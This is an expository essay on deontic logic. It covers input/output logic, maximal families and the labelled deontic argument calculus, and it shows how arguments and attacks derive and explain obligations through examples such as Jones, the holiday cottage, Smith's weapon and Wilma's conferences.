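Reusable output, out₃, adds chaining, the deontic detachment that caused trouble for Jones. Van Berkel and Straßer, in their 2024 paper, define it as a repeated calculation. It starts with O₀ = out₁(N, F), and each further round feeds the obligations found so far back in, together with the facts:

Oᵢ₊₁ = Cn(Oᵢ ∪ out₁(N, Oᵢ ∪ F))

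The sign ∪ denotes the union of two sets, and the output is everything that appears in at least one round. If it is not yet known whether Jones will go, the first round gives h from (⊤, h), the second gives t from (h, t), and later rounds add nothing. Reusable basic output, out₄, combines chaining with reasoning by cases.

Whether to allow chaining depends on what the norms are about. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss two examples from Makinson. In the first, a publisher's instructions require a 12-point font for a text area of 25 by 15 cm, and 10-point references if the main text is in 12 points. An author with that text area can conclude that the references should be in 10 points. In the second, John ought to pay Peter the $1,000 he owes, and Peter must give him a receipt if he pays. Peter has no duty to write the receipt until John pays. Makinson attributes the difference to time and to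 who bears each duty, since the receipt comes after the payment and is Peter's responsibility rather than John's.

Pigozzi and van der Torre propose that an agent may assume its own compliance but not anyone else's. Their procedure computes each agent's obligations separately, chaining only through duties that the same agent bears, and then pools the results. The author is still obliged to use 10-point references. John has a duty to pay, but Peter has no duty until the payment is a fact. This seems right for software that works alongside people who may not do what they should, although it leaves the question of time open.

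The last variant, throughput, passes the facts into the output. Van Berkel (2023) remarks in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* that this makes more sense for beliefs than for duties. With throughput, Jones's staying at home would count as one of her obligations. Each of the four operations has a version with throughput, but two of these coincide, because cases and throughput together yield chaining. That combined operation is classical logic again. Makinson and van der Torre show that it treats each norm (a, b) as the ordinary sentence "not a, or b" and takes everything that follows from these sentences and the facts. Norms can then be reversed again, so a driver whose lights are off can conclude that it ought not to be night.

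### The rules for deriving pairs

One can also derive new pairs directly from the norms. In the table below, each rule licenses a step from some pairs to another.

| Rule | Step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening the input (SI) | from (a, b) to (c, b), if c implies a | Lights on at night, so lights on at night in the rain. |
| Weakening the output (WO) | from (a, b) to (a, c), if b implies c | At night, lights on and drive slowly, so at night, drive slowly. |
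| Conjunction (AND) | from (a, b) and (a, c) to (a, b ∧ c) | At night, lights on; at night, drive slowly; so at night, do both. |
| Cases (OR) | from (a, c) and (b, c) to (a ∨ b, c) | Lights on at night; lights on in mist; so lights on if it is night or misty. |
| Chaining (CT) | from (a, b) and (a ∧ b, c) to (a, c) | If a guest is coming, cook; if a guest is coming and you cook, lay the table; so if a guest is coming, lay the table. |
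| Identity (ID) | (a, a), from nothing | If it is night, it ought to be night. |

The first three rules match simple-minded output. Adding OR gives basic output, adding CT gives reusable output, and adding both gives reusable basic output. Adding ID to any of these systems gives its version with throughput. All the systems also include the trivial pair (⊤, ⊤), because whatever is true in every situation counts as an obligation, which is odd but harmless. In each system, the rules derive (a, b) from N if and only if b is in the output of N when a is the only fact.

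WO has been controversial since Alf Ross published an awkward example in 1941. If you ought to post a letter, the rule implies that you ought to post it or burn it, since posting it makes "post it or burn it" true. Pigozzi and van der Torre report that logicians usually attribute the problem to the ordinary meaning of "or", which suggests a free choice between the two. An agent that explains itself in English can't dismiss the problem so easily, because its listener will understand "or" in that ordinary sense.

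### When the output contradicts itself

All these operations have a serious defect in that a single conflict makes everything obligatory. Given that Jones stays at home, chaining makes both t and ¬t obligatory. AND combines these into t ∧ ¬t, and WO then makes every formula obligatory, since a contradiction implies everything.

Stopping AND from joining obligations that contradict each other would not be enough. In another article in the same issue of the *Journal of Applied Logics*, Parent and van der Torre give a pattern that gets around such a ban. Suppose a and ¬a are both obligatory, and let b be anything. WO gives a ∨ b from the first and ¬a ∨ b from the second. These two are consistent, so the restricted rule may join them, and together they imply b.

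The trouble can also arise without chaining. Makinson and van der Torre illustrate this with rules for a holiday cottage, adapted from Prakken and Sergot. The rules forbid fences and dogs, (⊤, ¬(f ∨ d)), but an owner who keeps a dog anyway must put up a fence and a warning sign, (d, f ∧ w). When there is a dog, the second norm requires a fence. But WO derives (⊤, ¬f) from the first norm, and SI then derives (d, ¬f), so a fence is also forbidden.

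The problem most obviously comes from SI, which extends a rule for cottages in general to cottages with dogs. But as Makinson and van der Torre say, abolishing SI would be heavy-handed, because it usually gives the right result. For example, a driver who must have the lights on at night still has that duty when it rains. *Rational Monotony in I/O Logic* describes a version of simple-minded output that replaces SI with a form of rational monotony. This principle comes from the study of defeasible reasoning and, roughly, lets someone add a condition to a rule unless the rules already support the opposite of that condition. They can therefore add rain to the rule about lights, but not a dog to the rule about cottages, since the first norm prohibits the dog.

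### Maximal families

Makinson and van der Torre's own solution, published in 2001, keeps the rules and removes norms. It borrows a technique from the logic of belief change, which cuts a set back only as far as necessary to avoid trouble. Let C be the set of constraints. A maximal family is a set N′ of norms from N such that

- out(N′, F) is consistent with C, and
- adding any further norm from N would destroy that consistency.

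If C is empty, the output only has to be free of contradictions. If C contains the facts, the output also has to be consistent with those facts. In the cottage example, suppose C contains the fact that there is a dog. The first norm requires that there be no dog, so it must be excluded. The only maximal family is then {(d, f ∧ w)}, so the cottage needs a fence and a sign.

When there are several maximal families, an agent's obligations can depend on whether it uses sceptical or credulous inference. Under sceptical inference, b is obligatory if it is in the output of every maximal family, and under credulous inference, if it is in the output of at least one. Thomason described the same choice for ties between extensions.

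Van Berkel and Straßer use the example of a borrowed weapon. Smith ought to return it to a colleague, (⊤, r), and ought to prevent a crime that the colleague plans to commit with it, (⊤, p). He can't do both, so ¬(r ∧ p) is a constraint, and each norm alone is a maximal family. Credulously, Smith has both duties. Sceptically, he has neither, but he ought to do one or the other, because r ∨ p follows from r in one family and from p in the other. Logicians call r ∨ p a floating conclusion, because every family supports it but no single argument for it survives in all of them. Stricter sceptics reject such conclusions for that reason. Their view has some appeal where explanations matter, since Smith could not be given a reason for doing one or the other that holds in both families.

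Families also connect this theory to Horty's. If each norm is read as a default and throughput and chaining are both allowed, the largest outputs of the maximal families, those not contained in another family's output, are exactly the extensions of Reiter's default logic, from which Horty started. (His ranking of defaults plays no part in this result, which Makinson and van der Torre report.)

They acknowledge a weakness of the construction, its dependence on how the norms are written. Suppose the drafter of the cottage rules splits the first norm into two, no fence and no dog, without changing what is required. The norm against dogs must still be dropped, but the norm against fences is consistent with the dog. It conflicts only with the requirement of a fence and a sign, so there are now two maximal families, and a fence is no longer obligatory under sceptical inference.

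Keeping norms whole can also remove too much. If the code contains only (⊤, ¬(f ∨ d)) and there is a dog, the whole norm is removed, including the ban on fences, which the dog does not violate. One could split every compound norm automatically beforehand, but Makinson and van der Torre say this "looks suspiciously like hacking" and doubt that it suits every example. Anyone who writes norms for an agent therefore has to decide which demands should be kept or removed together.

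### Jones's duties with and without the constraint

The knowledge base contains the fact ¬h and the norms (⊤, h), (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t). The calculation below uses reusable output, as van Berkel and Straßer do, so obligations can trigger norms.

First let C be empty. The three norms together give h, t and ¬t, which is inconsistent. Removing any one norm restores consistency, so there are three maximal families.

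| Maximal family | Obligations it yields |
|---|---|
| {(⊤, h), (h, t)} | h, t |
| {(⊤, h), (¬h, ¬t)} | h, ¬t |
| {(h, t), (¬h, ¬t)} | ¬t |

Credulous inference gives Jones a duty to tell from the first family and a duty not to tell from the others. Sceptical inference gives her neither, nor a duty to help, since the third family does not yield h. The three outputs share only h ∨ ¬t and its consequences, which means she ought not to tell her neighbours she is coming and then stay at home. This is sound advice, but it does not yield ¬t as an obligation, because the fact that she is staying at home is not part of the output and so cannot combine with h ∨ ¬t.

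If C is empty, chaining in the two families that contain (⊤, h) feeds the obligation h back in alongside the fact ¬h. Every condition follows from that contradiction, so any other norm Jones is under would also be triggered. For example, if a norm requiring her to clear the path when it snows were added to either family, she would be obliged to clear it even when it isn't snowing.

Now let C contain ¬h. Any family that includes (⊤, h) yields h, which contradicts the constraint, so this norm has to go. The other two can stay, and there is a single maximal family:

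{(h, t), (¬h, ¬t)}

The fact ¬h triggers (¬h, ¬t), which yields ¬t. Nothing triggers (h, t), because h is now neither a fact nor an obligation. Since there is only one family, sceptical and credulous inference both give the result that Jones ought not to tell. She has no duty to stay at home, because a constraint limits the output without adding to it.

The two calculations differ only in whether her obligations must be consistent with her staying at home. Makinson and van der Torre consider when to require this consistency, using a cottage code that prohibits fences and dogs but requires only a warning sign if there is a dog. When there is a dog, the resulting duties (no fence, no dog, a sign) are consistent with one another but not with the dog's presence. They suggest removing norms if nothing can be done about the dog, and perhaps leaving the output alone if the owner could still get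 rid of the dog. By the same test, ¬h belongs among the constraints once Jones can no longer go. Whoever supplies the constraints has to judge whether she still can, because input/output logic does not determine this.

### What the families and derivations leave unexplained

The second calculation gives Jones the right duty. By comparing the surviving family with the original norms, she can also see that (⊤, h) is missing, but the family is only a set of norms and does not record that the constraint ¬h removed (⊤, h). She can work this out with three norms. In a long code, however, a norm may drop out because it clashes with several others in combination, and comparing the sets will not show which ones. Van Berkel and Straßer identify this as the first gap in the theory. The missing explanation also cannot be stated as a conclusion in the pair notation, because "not" cannot be placed before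 a pair. Membership in a family does not explain much either, since (h, t) belongs to the surviving family but supports no duty.

The other gap concerns the obligations that do hold. When C is empty, the first family yields h ∧ t, and the rules prove it as follows:

1. (h, t), a norm
2. (⊤ ∧ h, t), from line 1 by SI
3. (⊤, h), a norm
4. (⊤, t), from lines 3 and 2 by CT
5. (⊤, h ∧ t), from lines 3 and 4 by AND

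The proof shows that, relative to this family, Jones ought to help and tell. If Jones asks why, the useful answer is that she ought to help and that, if she helps, she ought to tell. Both norms appear in the proof, but the rules derive new pairs from them, and the last line does not include them as reasons for the obligation. Line 4 even looks like a norm, "Jones ought to tell, whatever happens", although nobody issued such a norm.

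## Labels for facts, obligations and constraints

In Jones's case, the formula ¬h is both a fact and a constraint. It is a fact because she is staying at home, and as a fact it triggers the norm (¬h, ¬t). It is a constraint because her obligations have to be consistent with her staying at home. The norm (⊤, h) requires the opposite formula, h.

If a program stores these formulas without recording whether each is a fact, an obligation or a constraint, then detaching h from (⊤, h) leaves it with both h and ¬h, a contradiction in classical logic. But someone who ought to help and doesn't has violated a duty, and there is no contradiction in that. The obligation to help does conflict with ¬h when ¬h is a constraint. The program must therefore accept the obligation h alongside the fact ¬h but reject it alongside the constraint ¬h, even though the formulas are the same in both cases.

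*Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) gives a reason, dating back to the logician Bengt Hansson's work in 1969, for using one formula for both purposes. Hansson regarded the facts in this kind of reasoning as settled. What has happened cannot be undone, so if "ought" implies "can", an agent's obligations must be consistent with the facts.

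### The labelled language

Van Berkel and Straßer keep the parts separate by giving every ordinary formula a label, written as a superscript:

- ¬hᶠ means that it is a fact that Jones does not help;
- hᵒ means that it is obligatory that she helps;
- ¬hᶜ means that her obligations must be consistent with her not helping.

A label applies to the whole formula, so ¬hᶠ is short for (¬h)ᶠ. Norms remain pairs and have no label. Unlike input/output logic, the calculus treats these pairs as a special kind of formula that can appear in arguments alongside other formulas and can be negated.

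Jones's knowledge base now consists of the fact ¬hᶠ, her three norms and the constraint ¬hᶜ. By definition, a knowledge base contains no formula with the label o, so a program that reports an obligation must have derived it and can list the premises it used.

An argument Δ ⇒ Γ has a finite set of reasons on the left and at most one formula on the right. The simplest argument for an obligation is

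pᶠ, (p, q) ⇒ qᵒ

which one can read aloud as "It is a fact that p, and given p it is obligatory that q, so it is obligatory that q." If p stands for "it is night" and q for "the lights are on", the argument tells a driver to have the lights on. Without labels, its conclusion would be that the lights are on, and any driver who had forgotten them would be a counterexample.

### Rules for arguments about obligations

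The deontic argument calculus is a sequent calculus, a type of proof system that Gerhard Gentzen introduced in the 1930s. It starts with some arguments and uses rules to derive others from them. The table below gives the rules that support obligations, where Δ and Δ′ stand for any further reasons.

| Rule | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Base-logic step | aˣ ⇒ bˣ, if b follows from a in the base logic; x is f, o or c, the same on both sides |
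| Detachment | aᶠ, (a, b) ⇒ bᵒ |
| Cut | from Δ ⇒ a and a, Δ′ ⇒ b, to Δ, Δ′ ⇒ b |
| Tautologies | ⇒ (⊤, ⊤), with no reasons needed |
| Chaining | from aᶠ, Δ ⇒ b to aᵒ, Δ ⇒ b, if Δ contains a norm |
| Cases | from aᶠ, Δ ⇒ c and bᶠ, Δ′ ⇒ c, to (a ∨ b)ᶠ, Δ, Δ′ ⇒ c |
| Throughput | aᶠ ⇒ aᵒ |

Base-logic steps can also start from several formulas with the same label, or from none. In the rules for cut, chaining and cases, the conclusion can be any labelled formula or norm, or can be missing. Every version of the calculus has base-logic steps, detachment, cut and two rules for showing that norms are inapplicable. The other four rules are optional, so there are 16 versions.

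The abbreviations for these rules differ between papers. Detachment is "Detach" in the 2022 paper, "FDet" in van Berkel and Straßer's 2024 paper and "BDet" in the 2026 paper by van Berkel and Sabatini. Chaining is "L-CT", "DDet" and "SDet" respectively. Van Berkel and Sabatini also replace the label f with i, for "input", because they use the same rules for beliefs, where (a, b) means "if a, then b is believed".

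Cut joins two arguments. If one of them concludes a formula that the other uses as a reason, cut removes that formula and puts its own reasons in its place. Combined with base-logic steps, it does the work of three of the older rules for pairs. Take the norm (n, l), "at night, have your lights on", on a rainy night. A base-logic step gives (n ∧ r)ᶠ ⇒ nᶠ, detachment gives nᶠ, (n, l) ⇒ lᵒ, and cut joins them:

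(n ∧ r)ᶠ, (n, l) ⇒ lᵒ

The older rules would have produced a new pair for rainy nights, (n ∧ r, l). Here the reasoning changes only the facts, and the driver still sees the norm in the traffic code. Similarly, base-logic steps on obligations replace the rules for weakening and combining outputs.

The rule for cases also preserves the original norms. If the driver's sensor reports only that it is night or misty, the two norms about lights yield

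(n ∨ m)ᶠ, (n, l), (m, l) ⇒ lᵒ

and both norms appear as reasons, as they should, since neither would be enough without the other. In versions without throughput, the rule requires both of the arguments it combines to contain a norm.

Chaining lets an obligation trigger a norm as a fact would, provided that Δ contains a norm. Without this condition, the rule would derive hᵒ ⇒ hᶠ, "Jones ought to help, so she helps", from the trivial argument hᶠ ⇒ hᶠ. Van Berkel proves that the calculus as it stands allows no such inference, because only facts support conclusions about facts and only constraints support conclusions about constraints. He also proves that, without throughput, facts alone support no obligations except tautologies, so deriving any other obligation from facts requires a norm.

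Most sequent calculi also have a rule called weakening, which can add any formula to the reasons. Van Berkel omits it because an explanation should contain only the norms that produce the obligation. If the rule for cases is also absent, an argument for an obligation cannot include a norm that neither the facts nor other norms trigger, but it can still include a triggered norm that contributes nothing.

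### Deriving Jones's duty to tell

The argument that Jones ought to tell her neighbours she is coming uses two norms and no fact about whether she goes. The calculus derives this argument in six steps.

1. ⊤ᶠ, (⊤, h) ⇒ hᵒ, by detachment
2. hᶠ, (h, t) ⇒ tᵒ, by detachment
3. hᵒ, (h, t) ⇒ tᵒ, from line 2 by chaining
4. ⊤ᶠ, (⊤, h), (h, t) ⇒ tᵒ, from lines 1 and 3 by cut
5. ⇒ ⊤ᶠ, by a base-logic step, since ⊤ is always true
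6. (⊤, h), (h, t) ⇒ tᵒ, from lines 5 and 4 by cut

A derivation can pass through reasons that nobody holds, because an argument establishes only what its reasons would support. Line 2 is therefore a valid step even though Jones is not going to help. The reasons in the finished argument, however, must all come from the knowledge base. Lines 2 and 3 fail this test, since hᶠ is false and no obligation belongs to the knowledge base, but line 6 passes.

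Unlike the pair (⊤, t) in the older derivation, the last line contains both of the norms that explain why Jones ought to tell. The calculus can also reach the conclusion that she ought to help and tell. A base-logic step gives hᵒ, tᵒ ⇒ (h ∧ t)ᵒ, and cutting in the arguments for hᵒ and tᵒ produces

(⊤, h), (h, t) ⇒ (h ∧ t)ᵒ

where (⊤, h) appears only once, although the derivation uses it twice, because the reasons form a set.

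Labels do not remove every clash between what Jones ought to do and what she does. Without constraints, she can still have a duty to clear the path when it isn't snowing, and the calculus shows how it arises. With the norm written as (snow, clear), a base-logic step yields ¬hᶠ, hᶠ ⇒ snowᶠ, because the reasons contradict each other. Cutting this into the detachment for the new norm gives ¬hᶠ, hᶠ, (snow, clear) ⇒ clearᵒ. Chaining then turns hᶠ into hᵒ, and a last cut replaces hᵒ with the norm behind it:

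¬hᶠ, (⊤, h), (snow, clear) ⇒ clearᵒ

The problem arises because chaining is designed to treat an obligation as if the agent had already fulfilled it. This makes no sense when the facts include a violation of that obligation. The constraint ¬hᶜ solves this by making (⊤, h) inapplicable, which defeats the argument.

### The match with input/output logic

Van Berkel and Straßer prove that the calculus yields arguments for the same obligations as input/output logic. Let Δ be a finite set of facts, Θ a finite set of norms and b any formula. The argument

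Δᶠ, Θ ⇒ bᵒ

is derivable if and only if the older rules for pairs derive (a, b) from the norms in Θ, using all of them, where a is the conjunction of the facts in Δ. Both systems must have matching rules. With tautologies as its only optional rule, the calculus corresponds to simple-minded output. Cases, chaining and throughput correspond to the older rules OR, CT and ID.

One half of the proof shows how the calculus imitates each of the older rules. The most interesting is the rule for chaining pairs, which combines (a, b) and (a ∧ b, c) into (a, c). If the calculus has arguments that correspond to the first two pairs, the argument for c has (a ∧ b)ᶠ among its reasons. A base-logic step and a cut split this into aᶠ and bᶠ, chaining changes bᶠ to bᵒ, and another cut replaces bᵒ with the reasons for it. Chaining isn't allowed if the argument for c contains no norm. In that case, without throughput,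 c must be a tautology, which is obligatory anyway; with throughput, c follows by other steps.

The other half has to cover lines such as line 3 above, where an obligation appears among the reasons. No pair corresponds directly to such a line, so Van Berkel treats hᵒ on the left as if it were an unconditional norm (⊤, h). He shows that the result holds for a large class of base logics, including intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false.

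For an agent, this means that every obligation in the output has at least one argument built from facts and norms the agent already has, and that the agent can never produce an argument for an obligation that input/output logic would not derive from the same reasons. One program can therefore find the obligations and another can explain them. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, for example, studies how to compute a basis, a finite set of formulas from which the entire output follows. If the two programs use the same output operation, the calculus has an argument for every formula in the basis.

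The match includes unwelcome results. Someone who ought to post a letter still has an argument that they ought to post it or burn it. The theorem also concerns output before constraints have removed any norms, so Jones has one argument for telling and another for not telling. A derivable argument gives a reason for a duty, but an argument that one of the norms it uses is inapplicable may still defeat it.

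### What modal operators can express

Modal logic marks a formula's role with operators instead of labels, such as O for "it is obligatory that". These operators combine freely with "not", "or" and one another. Ciabattoni and colleagues start from Lennart Åqvist's logics, which express obligations of the form "b is obligatory given a", and add an obligation operator that allows factual detachment.

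Input/output logic can also be translated into modal logic. Van Berkel discusses a 2016 system by Straßer, Beirlaen and Van De Putte that has separate operators for input, output and constraints. Its formulas can express that one thing is not a reason for another, or is a reason against it. The system covers more input/output logics than the labelled calculus, but its creators did not connect it to formal argumentation. In a 2021 system by Lellmann, norms are two-place modal operators. This system does not need the cut rule, which makes automated proof search easier, but it does not handle constraints.

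Labels are much less expressive than operators because they attach only to complete formulas, and a labelled formula cannot become part of a larger one. For example, ¬tᵒ means that Jones ought not to tell, but no labelled formula can express that she has no duty to tell, because that would require "not" in front of tᵒ. To report that she has no such duty, an agent has to establish that no acceptable argument supports one. A labelled formula also cannot express that Jones has either a duty to help or a duty to pay while leaving open which.

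The labelled language also cannot express nested statements. For example, a constitution might require that citizens be permitted to appeal against a court's decision, which in modal logic is an obligation operator followed by a permission operator. The labelled language has no label for permission, and the conclusion of a norm must be an ordinary formula. Van Berkel sketches an extension in which some norms grant permissions and have conclusions with a label p, but leaves open whether it matches an input/output logic of permission. The extension would let the driver conclude that he may overtake, but it could not express the constitutional requirement, because a formula still could not carry one label inside another.

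In return, the labels make it easy to see which of an argument's reasons are facts and which are constraints, and the formulas inside the labels stay as simple as in input/output logic. Van Berkel chose labels largely to stay close to that logic. The choice seems reasonable for a traffic code or the Jones example, where every rule sets out what someone should do under some condition. It is less suitable for constitutional and procedural law, which is often about what other rules must permit.

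The labels also do not record who has a duty, so chaining would oblige Peter to write his receipt before John has paid him. Giving each agent a separate obligation label and allowing chaining only within one agent's duties might solve this.

### Labels that name possible worlds

Many proof systems for modal logic are also called "labelled", but their labels have a different purpose. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) uses labels of this other type for logics of agency. These "seeing to it that" (STIT) logics have operators for what an agent sees to, ought to see to and may see to. Each label in the paper's system names a possible world, and putting it in front of a formula means that the formula holds in that world.

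A world label therefore records where a formula is true, whereas the labels f, o and c mark its role in the reasoning as a fact, an obligation or a constraint. If t holds in two worlds, Jones tells her neighbours in both. By contrast, tᶠ means that she tells them, and tᵒ means only that she ought to. There are three role labels, while a proof about possible worlds can introduce as many world labels as it needs.

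World labels allow operators to be nested, so the language of Lyon and van Berkel can express that one agent ought to see to it that another is permitted to do something. The language also assigns obligations to particular agents, so it can distinguish John's duty from Peter's. The labels also help when a proof fails. The search procedure always terminates, and if it finds no proof, it builds a counter-model, a set of worlds in which the formula is false. Lyon and van Berkel use the procedure to check what an agent's duties are, whether a choice complies with them, and whether the agent can still fulfil them all together.

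Their language also has an operator for what is settled, meaning that no choice open to any agent could change it. This operator distinguishes the case where Jones is at home but could still go from the case where it is too late for him to go. The deontic argument calculus marks this difference only with the constraint ¬hᶜ.

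## Concluding that a norm is inapplicable

The constraint ¬hᶜ can be used to conclude that a norm is inapplicable, although it cannot support an obligation. Every version of the deontic argument calculus includes the two rules that make this inference possible.

| Rule | Step |
|---|---|
| Constraint | from Δ ⇒ aᵒ to Δ, ¬aᶜ ⇒ |
| Inapplicability | from Δ, (a, b) ⇒ to Δ ⇒ ¬(a, b) |

An arrow with nothing after it means that the reasons before it clash, so a reasoner cannot use them all together. The constraint rule covers reasons that make a obligatory when the agent's obligations must be consistent with ¬a. The inapplicability rule then lets a reasoner take any norm among the clashing reasons and conclude from the rest that this norm is inapplicable. Van Berkel and Straßer call these rules R-C and R-N. The names are Con and Ina in their 2024 paper, and IO1 and IO2 in the 2026 paper on proof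 search.

### From a clash to an inapplicable norm

The argument against Jones's duty to help takes five steps.

1. ⊤ᶠ, (⊤, h) ⇒ hᵒ, by detachment
2. ⊤ᶠ, (⊤, h), ¬hᶜ ⇒, by the constraint rule
3. ⊤ᶠ, ¬hᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, h), by the inapplicability rule
4. ⇒ ⊤ᶠ, by a base-logic step
5. ¬hᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, h), from lines 4 and 3 by cut

Jones may not use the norm about helping as a reason, because her duties must be consistent with her staying at home. The maximal family in her case also left out this norm, but without a reason. The argument does not use the fact ¬hᶠ, so it is unavailable if whoever writes the knowledge base enters ¬h only as a fact.

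Obligations can also clash with one another when there are no constraints. Since t and ¬t are contradictory, a base-logic step gives tᵒ, ¬tᵒ ⇒. Cutting in the arguments for telling and for not telling produces

¬hᶠ, (⊤, h), (h, t), (¬h, ¬t) ⇒

and the inapplicability rule can then single out any of the three norms:

- ¬hᶠ, (⊤, h), (h, t) ⇒ ¬(¬h, ¬t)
- ¬hᶠ, (⊤, h), (¬h, ¬t) ⇒ ¬(h, t)
- ¬hᶠ, (h, t), (¬h, ¬t) ⇒ ¬(⊤, h)

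The calculus does not select among these arguments. They correspond to Jones's three maximal families when there are no constraints, and each family leaves out one norm.

A program can check a proposed argument that a norm is inapplicable by reversing the steps. It puts the norm back among the reasons, sets the constraints aside, and looks for an obligation that the constraints rule out. For Jones, putting (⊤, h) back yields hᵒ, which ¬h rules out. Van Berkel and Sabatini use this equivalence so that their search procedures handle only arguments for obligations.

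### Attack and stable extensions

The only form of attack in the calculus is that an argument for ¬(a, b) attacks every argument that uses (a, b) as a reason. Van Berkel and Straßer leave out rebuttals, which oppose a conclusion without identifying which reason is at fault. An argument for ¬tᵒ therefore does not attack an argument for tᵒ. The conflict between them takes the form of attacks on the norms they use.

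To find out which arguments an agent can accept together, one collects all derivable arguments whose reasons belong to the knowledge base, along with the attacks between them. With the constraint ¬hᶜ in place, these are the most important ones for Jones:

| | Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | ¬hᶠ, (¬h, ¬t) ⇒ ¬tᵒ | none |
| B | ¬hᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, h) | C, D, E |
| C | (⊤, h) ⇒ hᵒ | none |
| D | (⊤, h), (h, t) ⇒ tᵒ | none |
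| E | ¬hᶠ, (⊤, h), (h, t) ⇒ ¬(¬h, ¬t) | A |

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member or itself. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Nothing can attack B, because B uses no norm, so B belongs to every stable extension. B attacks C, D and E, so none of them can belong to one. Only E attacks A, so no member attacks A, and A must also be a member. The only stable extension of the five arguments therefore consists of A and B. So Jones ought not to tell her neighbours, and B is the answer to the objection that she ought to help and therefore ought to tell.

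When there are several stable extensions, an agent can read off its duties in three ways:

- credulously, if at least one extension contains an argument for the duty;
- sceptically, if every extension contains an argument for it, though not necessarily the same one;
- strictly sceptically, if one and the same argument for it belongs to every extension.

For Jones all three give the same answer, since she has only one extension.

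### Smith's dilemma

Smith has a duty to return the borrowed weapon, (⊤, r), and a duty to prevent the crime, (⊤, p). Together they yield (r ∧ p)ᵒ, which conflicts with the constraint ¬(r ∧ p)ᶜ. We can then apply the inapplicability rule to conclude from either norm that the other is inapplicable.

| | Relying on (⊤, r) | Relying on (⊤, p) |
|---|---|---|
| Smith's duty | (⊤, r) ⇒ rᵒ | (⊤, p) ⇒ pᵒ |
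| A weaker duty | (⊤, r) ⇒ (r ∨ p)ᵒ | (⊤, p) ⇒ (r ∨ p)ᵒ |
| Case against the other norm | (⊤, r), ¬(r ∧ p)ᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, p) | (⊤, p), ¬(r ∧ p)ᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, r) |

Each argument in the bottom row attacks all three arguments in the opposite column. Each column is therefore a stable extension if we consider only these six arguments. As with the maximal families, Smith has each duty credulously but neither sceptically. No extension requires him to do both, because any argument for r ∧ p needs both norms.

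The sceptical readings give different results for the floating conclusion "return the weapon or prevent the crime". Both extensions contain an argument for it, so it holds under the ordinary sceptical reading, but it does not hold under the strict one because each extension attacks the other's argument.

The best argument for accepting this conclusion is that rejecting it would leave Smith free to do nothing. If he keeps the weapon in a drawer and also lets the crime go ahead by some other means, he has failed in his duties on every defensible view of them. The stricter sceptics can reply that "whichever norm counts, I must do one or the other" is a statement about the two extensions, not an argument within either.

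These considerations support different readings because deciding what conduct is wrong is a different task from stating a reason. A normative supervisor could reasonably use the ordinary sceptical reading to rule out doing nothing, but an agent that has to cite a reason nobody can dispute needs the strict reading.

### Why the extensions match the maximal families

Van Berkel and Straßer prove that stable extensions correspond exactly to maximal families. All the arguments that can be built from the facts, the constraints and a given maximal family form a stable extension, and every stable extension arises in this way. The theorem holds for all the input/output logics covered by the calculus. An obligation is therefore credulous in the argumentation framework exactly when it is credulous in the older theory, and the same holds for sceptical obligations.

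The proof relies on the inapplicability rule. Suppose an argument built from N′ concluded that some norm in N′ is inapplicable. Putting that norm back among the argument's reasons would create a clash within N′, but a maximal family by definition contains no such clash. The set is therefore conflict-free.

Any argument outside the set must use some norm (a, b) that is not in N′. Since N′ is maximal, adding (a, b) to N′ would make its output inconsistent with the constraints. The constraint and inapplicability rules then give an argument for ¬(a, b) whose other reasons all come from F, N′ and C. This argument belongs to the set and attacks the one outside it.

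This part of the proof guarantees that, for each missing norm, an argument shows which facts, constraints and remaining norms exclude it. Maximal families do not provide this explanation.

The match also ensures that an agent always has an answer. In versions without throughput, the empty set of norms yields only tautologies, which are consistent with any consistent constraints. One can add norms until any further norm would violate consistency, so there is always at least one maximal family and hence at least one stable extension. Argumentation frameworks in general may have no stable extension, for example when an argument attacks itself and nothing else attacks it.

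Van Berkel and Sabatini give a quick test for credulous acceptance. Once a program has found a derivation of an argument, it joins the conclusions of all the argument's norms with "and" and checks whether the result is consistent with the constraints. If it is, some stable extension contains the argument. In Smith's case, r passes the test and r ∧ p fails.

The test seems too strict for versions that allow reasoning by cases. Suppose a patient has one of two illnesses, and one requires a drug with food while the other requires the same drug without food. She ought to take the drug in either case, and the norms do not conflict because they concern different illnesses. But the argument that she ought to take the drug would fail the test, because "with food" and "without food" are contradictory.

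### Norms that cannot apply together

The original inapplicability rule can express a reason against one norm at a time. Smith might want to know something simpler, namely that he can't rely on both norms at once. Arieli, van Berkel and Straßer, in *Defeasible Normative Reasoning* (2024), generalize the rule so that it can move a whole set of norms to the right of the arrow. For Smith this gives

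¬(r ∧ p)ᶜ ⇒ ¬{(⊤, r), (⊤, p)}

which means that the two norms are jointly inapplicable. The argument uses no norm, so nothing can attack it. It attacks any argument that uses both norms but leaves arguments that use only one of them alone.

Arieli and colleagues show why this matters with the example of Wilma, who has registered for two conferences. Each registration gives her a duty to attend. She has also promised her supervisor to attend at least one, and if she attends either, she ought to apply for funding. Then the organizers announce that the conferences are on the same day, far apart. If g₁ and g₂ stand for the registrations, m for the promise, s₁ and s₂ for attending, and x for applying, her norms are (g₁, s₁), (g₂, s₂), (m, s₁ ∨ s₂), (s₁, x) and (s₂, x), and the constraint is ¬(s₁ ∧ s₂).

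Nothing is wrong with her promise, since she can keep it by going to either conference. But the original rule allows a reasoner to blame the promise for a clash that it did not cause. The two conference norms already clash with the constraint. A reasoner can add the norm about the promise to the clashing reasons, although it contributes nothing, and then single it out:

g₁ᶠ, g₂ᶠ, mᶠ, ¬(s₁ ∧ s₂)ᶜ, (g₁, s₁), (g₂, s₂) ⇒ ¬(m, s₁ ∨ s₂)

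This argument is in no stable extension, because every such extension rejects one of the conference norms. But it is a problem for an agent that wants to build up a set of undisputed arguments step by step. To counter it, the agent has to reject one of the conference norms, and the arguments for doing so attack each other. Joint inapplicability lets the agent reply that the argument relies on two norms that cannot apply together, without choosing which one to reject.

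### Undisputed arguments

The usual way to collect undisputed arguments is to build the grounded extension. The construction starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds every argument that these defend by attacking its attackers, and repeats until there is nothing left to add. In general this can take many rounds, but Van Berkel and Straßer prove that two are always enough once the calculus includes joint inapplicability. They also prove that the grounded extension contains exactly the arguments that belong to every stable extension, which are the ones accepted on the strict sceptical reading.

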